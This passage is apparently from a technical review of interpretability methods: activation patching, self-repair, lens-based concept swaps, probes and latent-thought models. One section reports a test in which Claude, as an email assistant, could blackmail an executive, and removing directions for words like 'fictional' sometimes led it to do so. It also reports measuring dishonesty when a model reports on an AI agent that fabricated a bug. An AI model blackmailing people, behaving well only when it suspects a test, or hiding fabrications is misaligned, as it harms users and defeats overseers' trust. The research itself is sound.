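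A flip rate of 60% means that the answer changed on 60 out of 100 prompts. It doesn't mean that each answer depends 60% on the step, and it doesn't show whether the Dallas prompt is among the 60. A single run can show that the model needed Texas for this answer, but not that it generally answers such questions this way.

### Necessary and sufficient

*How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes two experiments. Noising copies a state from a changed prompt into the ordinary run, to test whether the ordinary state is necessary for the answer. Denoising copies the ordinary state into the run on the changed prompt, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The two can give opposite results, as in the earlier example where either of two numbers was enough for "yes". The table compares such a case with one where the model needs both states, A and B.

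| How A and B produce "yes" | Remove only A | Remove both | Restore only A in a run without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model requires both | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| Either is enough | "Yes" | "No" | "Yes" |

If the model requires both states A and B, then A is necessary but not sufficient. If either state is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version: noising cannot find all the inputs when any one of them is enough, and denoising cannot find them all when the model requires every one. Both methods work when the inputs' contributions are additive.

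Sufficiency is easy to overinterpret, because a state in a high layer carries the results of the layers below it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring either of its inputs alone is not. Someone who used only denoising would find the neuron and miss the steps that led to it. Likewise, a late state that already contains "Austin" is sufficient for the answer, whether or not the model went through Texas.

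### When a backup takes over

Philosophers call a decision overdetermined when either of two states is enough to produce it. In an example from *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane and Julie both poison Bob. Either poison alone would have killed him, so by the simple test neither caused his death. If a model represents Texas in two places, removing only one copy may likewise leave its decision unchanged.

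A related case is preemption, where one cause produces the effect but another would have produced it if the first had failed. Suppose Jane poisons Bob, and Julie is waiting to poison him only if Jane fails. Removing Jane's poison still wouldn't save Bob, even though it killed him.

McGrath and colleagues found behaviour of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind and named it the Hydra effect. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, after they removed the attention output at layer 18, the attention block at layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the top word's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

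Repair on this scale can hide a large contribution if a researcher looks only at the final answer. Suppose a block adds 5 to the logit for "Austin", which leads the second-place word by 3. Without repair, removing the block would put "Austin" 2 behind. If later blocks restore 70% of the loss, the logit for "Austin" falls by only 1.5, so "Austin" still wins and the researcher records no flip.

Removing a step can also have no effect because the model was already cancelling its contribution. McGrath and colleagues compare this erasure with self-repair, where the model compensates for the removal, in a toy model with an input $u$, a state $x=u$ and an output $y=x+f(x,u)$. With erasure, $f=-x$, so the output is zero both before and after a researcher sets $x$ to zero. With self-repair, $f$ is zero in the ordinary run and becomes $u$ after the removal, so the output is $u$ both times. The total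 effect is zero in both cases, but only the self-repairing model normally gets its output from $x$. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by comparing the direct effects of later blocks before and after the removal.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

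If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Researchers have found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the head's lost contribution, and the model predicted better without the head. We therefore can't infer much about a particular run from an average repair of 70%.

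Not all of this repair comes from other components taking over. Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part, possibly 30%, to the final normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream's vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and nothing else can respond, then

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

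For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.05. Removing the head changes the logit by only $0.5-0.525=-0.025$, so the head seems to do almost nothing, even though no backup exists.

Partial cancellation also happens without any edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. The later layer's correction also varied with the strength of the earlier layer's contribution. Removing a layer's contribution should therefore also weaken the correction, making the total effect smaller than expected from the contribution alone.

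These experiments study the outputs of heads, blocks and layers, so they don't show how often a model restores a particular intermediate, such as Texas, after a researcher removes it. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace the missing intermediate information or only the missing support for the answer. Still, if removing a step doesn't change the answer, that is weak evidence that the model didn't use the step.

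Researchers can look for backups by removing several states together, but the number of tests grows quickly. The Dallas sentence has 272 sites in Gemma-3-4B, which form 36,856 pairs. Holding later states at their ordinary values stops a backup from responding, but it also blocks the step's normal indirect effect and doesn't remove a second copy that was active all along. McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causality, which try to identify what caused an outcome in a particular case. Roughly, such a theory can count Jane's poison as a cause because Bob's death would depend on it if Julie had not acted.

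### When removal only does damage

Removal can also make a step look necessary when it isn't. A state at the word "Colosseum" may record that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and which landmark it names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that an ablation can affect the model by removing any of this information. If zeroing the state stops the model from answering "Rome", the model may have lost the landmark or the information about what kind of sentence it has to complete. Copying in a state from a prompt about the Louvre is a narrower test because it mainly changes the landmark.

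Measuring effects doesn't show whether the model used a step or the edit damaged later computation, either. Suppose the intermediate step "Texas" has no direct effect on the logit for "Austin", but removing it lowers that logit by 4. The later layers may have needed Texas to look up the capital, or the edit may have disrupted them. Rushing and Nanda's formula gives $-4$ in both cases. They call it downstream breakage when a head directly raises the answer's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by more than the direct effect, but the extra drop could equally come from later components that used the head's output.

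A better control is to remove something else of the same kind and size. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model must then name either the implied country or a different one. On 63 of these items, the researchers removed the concept's Jacobian-lens direction in the layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth.

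After an edit suppressed the model's early representation of an implied concept, such as France, the model could still name the concept almost as well as before. But when it was supposed to avoid naming the concept, it did so about five times as often as it had without the edit. An equally large edit that suppressed another concept of the same category raised this error rate much less, so general damage doesn't explain most of the effect. The model apparently needs the early representation of France to avoid saying "France", but not to say it. Whether a decision needs a step can therefore depend on the question, even when the sentence before the question is the same.

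### Swapping spider for ant

A swap doesn't have the same problem with damage, because it should produce a particular new answer if the decision depends on the step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model has to identify the spider, which neither the prompt nor the answer "8" names. When they swapped the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" at all token positions, the model's top answer became "6".

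Swapping a word the model has planned can also change the words before it. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed the rhyme "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

The researchers ran a larger test on 50 two-step factual questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

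A failed swap may mean only that the direction is a poor match for what the model uses, as with the antonyms in Gemma. In a related experiment, swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps also succeed much less often for concepts that take several tokens to write.

### Whether the swap supplies the answer

The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the answer, "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediates or the answers over different ranges of layers. If swapping the intermediate worked only because its direction contained the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

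In another experiment, the researchers replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, using the same swap each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. This makes a hidden answer even less likely, because if the direction for "China" simply contained the answer "Beijing", it could not explain the other two answers.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer, and at double strength 101 did. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. The evidence that one representation serves many purposes is strong for countries but not for every kind of concept.

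Nanda considers a subtler alternative, in which the model has a general direction for everything French. Adding "country" to it would give France, and adding "capital" would give Paris. The model could find the answer by addition, without first identifying the country to look up its capital. The experiment with several questions doesn't rule this out, because a general direction for everything Chinese could also explain all three answers. The difference in depth is evidence against this alternative, since a shared direction should make both swaps effective at similar layers.

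However, that difference is a median, and individual prompts may not show it. In Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate were about equally effective on some prompts. The arithmetic swaps are harder to explain as adding themes, because inserting the same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced.

### Which part of the representation matters

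Successful swaps along word directions show that these directions can carry an intermediate, but other parts of the hidden state might carry it equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For China, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The resulting direction, called a probe, represents China in the model's states.

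Each probe was split into a sum of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The sum accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping only the sum produced the new answer on 61% of 90 two-step prompts, about the same as the 60% for the ordinary swap of word directions. Swapping the remainder produced it on 28%.

The researchers then tested whether the remainder affects the answer through the word coordinates. When they swapped the remainder again while holding the intermediate's word coordinates at their values from the unedited run, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. The word-aligned part therefore mediates most of the remainder's effect. The new remainder leads later layers to write the new concept into the word coordinates, and the model answers from there.

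The 6% may understate what the remainder can do by itself, though, because the researchers hold the word coordinates fixed, and these still represent the old intermediate and support the old answer. If the model combines the two parts, as the toy model does when it multiplies its two numbers, the remainder may have little effect unless the word coordinates match it. The experiment shows that the remainder rarely overrides the words, but not that the model would ignore the remainder if the words were absent.

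### Why a successful swap does not show need

A successful swap shows that later layers use the content of a state to compute the answer, but the model might still have computed the original answer in another way without that content.

Suppose the step "Texas" adds 3 to the logit for "Austin", a memorised link from Dallas adds another 2, and all other answers are at 0. Swapping Texas for California lowers "Austin" to 2 and raises "Sacramento" to 3, so the answer changes. Removing Texas also lowers "Austin" to 2, but the other answers stay at 0 and the model still outputs "Austin", so this decision doesn't need the Texas step even though the model uses it.

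If the memorised link added 4 instead of 2, the swap would also fail, even though Texas would still contribute the same amount. A 70% success rate therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that need the intermediate or the share that use it. The only way to test for need is to remove the intermediate and replace it with something that supports no other answer.

### Removing the words

Gurnee and colleagues also removed many word directions at once. At every token position, across a band of layers, they set the state's component along each of the ten most active word directions to zero. They excluded the model's ten most likely next words in the unedited run, so that the edit wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer. They tested three strengths of this edit, each covering a different range of layers.

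Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of the two-step questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero under the heaviest removal. The edit covers every position and many layers, so a second copy of the intermediate at another position would do little to preserve the answer if that copy is also among the most active words. But the edit removes many words at once, so the result shows only that the model needs something among them, not that any particular answer needs "Texas".

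General damage to the model does not explain this result well, because the removal changed predictions far less at most positions in ordinary text than on two-step questions. Where it did change the prediction, the output often remained fluent but no longer reflected something the model had to infer, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

The researchers then tested fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. But it lowered Sonnet 4.5's performance well below that of the unedited Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, analogies, trivia, translation, summaries, sonnets and deciphering a simple code.

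The tasks also differ in what the model must produce. Most of the tasks on which performance held up let the model choose among a few options or copy from a text, which a moderately damaged model might still do well. Most of the others require it to produce the right words itself. This difference doesn't explain the mathematics results. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, performance held up substantially better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, even though a written solution requires many more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down an intermediate result reduces the need to hold it internally.

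### When the model writes longer text

Nanda finds edits less reliable as evidence when the model writes longer text. Removing a word's direction may only make the model less likely to say that word. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so a small early change can alter later behaviour, even if the removed concept played no part in the model's internal reasoning.

The objection applies to a test in which Claude plays an email assistant that could blackmail an executive. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the directions for these words could lead Claude to blackmail the executive. Perhaps the model needed to recognise the test to behave well, but the edit may also have stopped it from writing that the scenario looked artificial, a remark that might have steered the rest of its response. Nanda still thinks there is probably some internal effect, because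 the unedited model never blackmailed the executive, even when it didn't make such a remark.

A training experiment with Haiku 4.5 raises the same difficulty. Researchers trained the model to write ethical reflections when asked, then had it report on work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so the edit doesn't make reports more dishonest in general. However, the trained model improved mainly by openly admitting the fabrication, and removing the directions may have just made such admissions harder to write.

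The spider experiment avoids the problem because the edit swaps one animal for another and the researchers measure only the next word, a number. For longer texts, researchers can keep the wording fixed and compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without the edit. Any difference then comes from the model's internal states, because the text is the same in both runs.

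## Readable is not the same as used

A hidden state can contain a reasoning step that doesn't affect the answer, and an answer can also depend on a step that no lens shows. A step is readable at a site, for a given readout, if the readout finds it there more reliably than it finds a comparable wrong word. The step is used at that site in a given task if changing it there changes the decision in the way its content implies. For example, replacing Texas with California should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

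This distinction is older than the Jacobian lens. Researchers have long trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a hidden state. A probe that does well shows that the hidden state contains the information, unless the probe has memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the model used the information, by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how the model's performance changed.

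The two properties can combine in four ways:

| | Editing it changes the answer | Editing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A lens shows it** | Texas, at the token "Dallas" | Texas, at the last token; a passage's language, when the model continues the passage |
| **A lens does not show it** | A word the model has to translate, at its own token | The length of a line, when the model wraps text (at first sight) |

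### Texas at two tokens

In Gemma-3-4B-it, the Jacobian lens shows Texas at two token positions in the Dallas question. At "Dallas", it is among the top five words from layer 6 and becomes the top word at layer 28. At the last token, "is", it enters the top five at layer 23 and is the top word at layer 25. Nothing in the readout suggests that the model treats the two positions differently.

Zahedi and colleagues edited both. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21, at strength 4, changed the answer from Austin (92% probability) to Sacramento (89%). Across 40 pairs of US cities, the same kind of swap gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. For cities outside the US, swapping the country at layer 18 gave the new country's capital in 98% of cases. Copying the whole internal state from a prompt about the other city did no better, and random edits never worked.

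They also swapped the city instead of the state, replacing the direction for "Dallas" with the one for "Oakland". This succeeded in only 65% of US pairs and 85% of the others. The later layers therefore seem to depend more on the state or country the model has computed at this token than on the name of the city.

Swapping the state or country at the last token gave the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs and 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, the model answered "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from its representation of Texas at the city token, not the one at the last token.

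The result for the city token is very strong, but the one for the last token is less certain. In high layers, a word's Jacobian direction is close to the direction that makes the model say the word, so an edit there may push the model to say "California" regardless of the edit's other effects. The success rate counts only the top answer, so it would not show whether the swap also made "Sacramento" more likely than "Austin".

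### When later tokens have already read the state

A swap can also fail because it comes after attention has copied the information into later columns. Zahedi and colleagues call the point where this copying happens the handoff.

To find the layer at which later tokens no longer need the city token, researchers patch its state from the question about Oakland into the question about Dallas, one layer at a time. If the answer changes at layer 24 but not at layer 25, the city information used for the answer had already reached the later tokens by layer 25.

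That is what happened on the Dallas question. Copying the last token's state had the opposite pattern, with no effect through layer 24 and a changed answer from layer 25 onward. Together, the two series show that the information behind the answer moves from one column to the other at this depth. In the earlier test with Russia and Japan, it moved at layer 22, so researchers have to locate the layer again for each kind of prompt.

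From layer 25 on, copying the whole state at the last token changes the answer, but swapping only Texas within that state does not. Something else in the state must therefore carry the difference between the two cities. It may be an early form of the capital, since "Austin" enters the lens's top five one layer later.

### One passage, four tasks

A model can use the same content for one task and not for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with eight short passages whose language is obvious but never named. Claude had one of four tasks:

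- **Report:** name the language.
- **Inference:** answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it.
- **Continuation:** write the next part of the passage.
- **Anomaly detection:** say whether the passage changes language partway through.

The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four tasks. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at every token of the question. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for an author, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. Across the eight passages, reports and inferences followed the swap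 on essentially every trial, while continuing the text and noticing the inserted sentence hardly changed.

The swap covered only the question, so the passage's tokens kept their ordinary states. A model can continue a Spanish text by attending to its Spanish words, and it may have detected the French sentence while processing the passage. The experiment shows that these two tasks don't need the word "Spanish" at the question, but not whether they need it somewhere in the passage.

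Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, ran a related test on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt contains a passage and a table that assigns letters to four languages. Only the final instruction differs. It asks which language the passage is in, which letter that language has in the table, or whether the passage contains a question mark, which has nothing to do with the language. A single linear probe, trained on several tasks together, picked the correct language out of twenty in 58% of the question-mark prompts and 81% of the prompts that asked for the language. With shuffled labels, the same procedure reached 9%.

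To find out which tasks the model used this information for, Mazaheri replaced the state at layer 39 of 64 with its average over other prompts for the same task. Accuracy at naming the language fell from 98% to 38%, and accuracy at giving the letter fell by 12 percentage points. Accuracy on the question-mark task rose by 8 points, so the model can do that task without the information, even though the language is readable there too.

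Part of the reason is that attention carries more information about the passage's language to the question when the task requires it. Mazaheri copied the attention block's output at layer 39 from a prompt whose passage was in another language. On a logarithmic scale, this moved the lens's ranking of that language about 16 times as far when the task was to give the letter as when it was to look for a question mark.

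An edit may not last through later layers, which complicates all such tests. Mazaheri found this by copying whole states into lower layers. When Mazaheri inserted another language at layer 33, no trace of it remained in later layers. About half of the effect survived when the insertion was at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. Mazaheri suspects that later layers attend to the unedited passage again and recompute its language, which would be another case of self-repair, but other explanations also fit.

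### Words the lens cannot find

Content can also be used without being readable, as in the antonym and translation tasks that Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma. Copying the whole state at the word's token usually changed the answer, but swaps along lens directions almost never did.

The word must be present in some form, because its column begins as that word's embedding, so a failure to read it reflects a limit of the lens. To see how much the lens misses, the researchers compared its scores before and after copying a state at layer 12. For countries, the new country was among the five words whose scores rose most in 65% of pairs. The new word ranked about 1,100th for antonyms and about 2,100th for translations, behind many formatting tokens.

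In one prompt, the lens shows a word while the answer still depends on that word's token. The model has to give the opposite of "undue", and the experiment swaps "undue" for "rural" at different layers. At layer 12, the lens shows only formatting tokens for both words, and the swap fails. At layer 18, it shows "undue" and "carelessness" for "undue", and "countryside" and "farmland" for "rural", and the swap changes the answer to "urban". By layer 21, information about the original word has already passed to later tokens, so the swap fails again. This was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which the swap worked at any layer. For "comfortable", the lens doesn't rank the word in its top five until layer 23, when the answer no longer depends on that word's token.

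This fits the earlier explanation that the lens averages over a word's different senses. The word's sense in context becomes clear only around layer 16, when few layers remain before the handoff. A name such as "France" doesn't have this ambiguity, and the lens ranks it first or second at its own token from layer 1.

### The length of a line

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses line breaks to test the last combination, content that is neither readable nor used. The researchers showed Claude eleven passages in which every line was about the same length. In one condition, the model continued the passage and broke its lines at roughly the right place, while the lens showed essentially no numbers anywhere in the prompt. The researchers then applied an edit that replaced each number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, and the line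 breaks did not move.

The numbers appeared when the task required them. When the model was asked for the length of a line in one passage, it answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions. The same edit changed the answer to 65. When the model was asked only for the first letter of that number, it answered "F", for "forty-six". The lens showed numbers at even more positions, although the model never wrote one, and the edit changed the answer to "S".

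To wrap text, the model still needs some estimate of how long the current line is, so that it can tell whether the next word fits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku without using a lens. A linear probe on the states after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. The average states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.

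The model also uses this count. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from a single early layer, the model's predictions became much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they removed random dimensions. They then changed the count directly, with the same kind of edit used to locate the steps of the arithmetic chain. In the prompt they edited, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Changing the count changed the model's prediction of whether the line should end.

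Line length, like the antonyms, is therefore content that the model uses but the lens can't read. The lens gives little but noise in the early layers where Haiku represents the count. It also uses one direction per number word, which may be a poor match for a count represented as a curve through six dimensions. The two experiments used different Claude models, so this conclusion isn't certain, but both models wrap text well and would need similar information to do it.

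Verb tense shows a similar gap. On past-tense sentences, the output of a probe for tense rose by about six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the part that the lens can express. The word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking, but it did appear when they asked the model what tense a passage was in.

The Dallas question has a better example of content that is neither readable nor used. At the last token, Texas is not in the lens's top five before layer 23. Replacing the whole hidden state there with the one from the Oakland prompt also leaves the answer unchanged. This test doesn't depend on the lens, because the copy would carry over California however the model encoded it. The one remaining possibility is that the model used something at that site and compensated for the edit using the Dallas column, as Mazaheri suspects for the language passages.

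### Strong readings with weak effects

Interventions that change a lens's reading by similar amounts can have very different effects on the answer. Mazaheri separately copied the whole hidden state, the attention block's output, and a single attention head's output at layer 39 from a prompt with a passage in another language. All three raised the other language in the lens's ranking by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Among 80 pairs, copying the hidden state made the model choose the letter implied by the new language in 29, copying the attention output did so in one, and copying the head's output did so in none.

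Trained probes have a similar weakness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into a sum of many learned directions called features. The features most important to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those most important to the model. Removing features important to both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. A probe may therefore be accurate largely because of information that the model does not use.

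Researchers may also be able to read a difference they can't edit. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) finds that two reasons a model might agree with a user, compliance and factual agreement, occupy different parts of the hidden state. But adding a vector computed from both kinds of agreement affected both equally. The paper notes that edits to smaller components, such as individual attention heads, might separate them.

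### Readability and effect during training

All these experiments use finished models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asks whether content becomes readable and starts to affect the answer at the same time during training. The study covers six models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun uses copies that Pythia's developers saved at eight points in training, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four kinds of task all have controlled answer formats. Some, for example, add misleading cues or set the right answer against one the model already favours.

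Xun measures three quantities. The first is how well a linear probe can read the target from the hidden state. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is how well the model's own output separates the same examples. This uses the answer score, the lead of the right token $t^*$ over its strongest rival:

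$$s(x)=z_{t^*}(x)-\max_{t\neq t^*}z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The third is the effect of adding the probe's direction $\hat w$, which has length one, to the state at the probe's site:

$$e(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x\mid\operatorname{do}(h=h+\lambda\hat w))-s(x)\big],\qquad z_e=\frac{e-\mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of adding random directions of the same length at the same site. Xun treats an effect as real only if $z_e$ is at least 2 or at most $-2$.

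The probe scored at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onward, but the output improved much more slowly. In the largest model, the output's score rose from 0.524, barely above chance, to 0.909 at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. It helped significantly only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

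About two of the 48 results would pass the threshold by chance. The four harmful results are harder to attribute to chance because they have the same sign and occur close together in training. The single helpful result is doubtful. No effect in the study exceeded 0.016 logits, which is less than half the typical effect of a random direction in the largest model (0.033).

Xun fixed the hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data. Xun also required each model's files for different training steps to differ, and this check exposed a corrupted public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The two main hypotheses, about how the onset of these abilities changes with model size and training time, were both left undecided. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, gave results in the same direction, but they count as weak evidence under Xun's own rules.

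In Xun's interpretation, training writes the target into the state more and more strongly while the output depends on it less and less. The typical size of the state's component along $\hat w$, called headroom and written $C$, grew by a factor of up to 57 during training. At the end of training, the ratio $e(1)/C$ was below about 0.11% in the three largest models. But this ratio falls automatically as $C$ grows, because the edit always has length one. If effects are proportional to the size of the edit, the whole component contributes about $C\cdot e(1)$. For the finished 12-billion-parameter model, $C$ is 2.16 and $e(1)$ is about 0.0023, so the contribution is about 0.005 logits. This is close to zero, which supports the claim that the output depends little on this direction, but not the claim that it depends on it less as training proceeds.

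The random directions show that the probe's direction is no better than others of the same length, but not that the edits were large enough for any direction to matter. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, but Xun's basic edit has length one, while Zahedi and colleagues got their reliable pushes with a vector as long as the hidden state itself.

The probe's nearly perfect score at step 1,000 may also reveal little about the model. After so little training, a probe can probably pick up the target from the words of the prompt, before the model has learned to compute anything with them. The results at the end of training are more informative. By then the larger models' output separates right from wrong answers, so they must use the relevant information in some form, yet the probe's direction still has no effect. The model may use other directions, as Tiwari and colleagues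 found for the truth probe. *Lagged Coupling* is therefore good evidence that an accurate probe need not provide a way to change the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

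## Steps in models that reason without words

In an ordinary language model, the hidden state that holds a step such as "Texas" also holds a lot of other information. A latent thought has its own position between the question and the answer, so researchers can overwrite the whole step without changing the question.

### How Coconut and CODI learn to reason

Most research on latent thoughts uses two training methods, Coconut (chain of continuous thought) and CODI (continuous chain of thought via self-distillation). Both produce models that read a question $x$ and a marker that opens the reasoning, and then feed their own hidden states back in:

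$$h_t=F(x,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}),\qquad e_t=g(h_t).$$

Here $F$ is a pass through all the layers, $h_t$ is the state at the top of the last column, and $e_t$ is the next input. The function $g$ returns the state unchanged in Coconut and is a small trained network in CODI. After a fixed number of thoughts, usually six, a second marker switches the model back to words, and it answers.

Coconut first trains a model to write out every step of a solution. In one training problem, 30% of 600 employees got a promotion and 10% got a bonus, and the model must find how many got neither. The written solution has three steps: 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, and 600 − 240 = 360. At each later stage, a latent thought replaces one more written step, until only the answer is left in words. The training objective covers only the remaining words, so the thoughts have no targets of their own.

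CODI trains one model in two modes at once. In one mode the model writes out its steps, and in the other it produces latent thoughts. A third term pulls together the two modes' hidden states just before the answer:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{written}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}+\gamma\,\lVert h^{\text{written}}-h^{\text{latent}}\rVert_1.$$

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms. The first two terms penalise wrong words. The last adjusts only the latent mode, which learns to reach the state that the written steps would have produced.

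*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compared the methods using GPT-2 Small and grade-school mathematics problems. A model trained to answer immediately got 16.8% right, and one that wrote out its steps got 41.6%, using 31 tokens on average. Coconut got 33.1% with about 9 tokens, and CODI got 42.2% with about 12.

### Removing one thought

Li and colleagues trained or obtained Coconut and CODI versions of three base models: GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. They tested them on 1,319 problems from GSM8K, the school-level mathematics set, and 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. In each run they set one of the six thoughts to zero and let the model recompute everything after it. If $y_i$ is the model's ordinary answer to question $i$, and $\tilde y_i^{(t)}$ its answer without thought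 $t$, the flip rate is

$$\operatorname{Flip}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\tilde y_i^{(t)}\ne y_i\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ counts 1 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise.

Several models had flip rates of around 0.1 to 0.2 or higher on GSM8K, while the rates on CommonsenseQA mostly stayed below 0.1. The rates also varied from step to step, often peaking in the middle of the sequence. Coconut models generally had higher flip rates than CODI models built on the same base, and stronger base models had lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the thoughts serve different functions and that arithmetic relies on them more than commonsense reasoning does.

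Even on GSM8K, most answers stay the same when any single thought is lost. But the flip rates for single thoughts don't determine how many answers depend on at least one thought. If each of the six rates were 15%, that share could range from 15%, if the same questions flipped every time, to 90%, if different ones did.

A flip also doesn't always turn a right answer wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right, and zeroing a thought turns 8 right answers wrong, 5 wrong answers right, and 7 wrong answers into other wrong ones. The flip rate is 20%, but accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points. The flip rate therefore shows that decisions depend on a thought, but it doesn't show that the thought is necessary for getting the answer right, which is how Li and colleagues sometimes describe it. Flip rates are also hard to compare between the two datasets. A disturbed model that picks at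 random among five options will still match its earlier answer a fifth of the time, while a disturbed calculation can end in almost any number, so it will rarely match by chance.

Replacing a thought with zeros, like other ablations, may give the model an unnatural input. Li and colleagues compared zeros with five alternatives, including the average thought at the same step and several kinds of noise, in a CODI version of Llama. The same steps remained sensitive, but weaker or noisier replacements usually flipped fewer answers. The evidence is therefore stronger for which steps are sensitive than for how often replacing them flips the answer.

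### Removing all the thoughts

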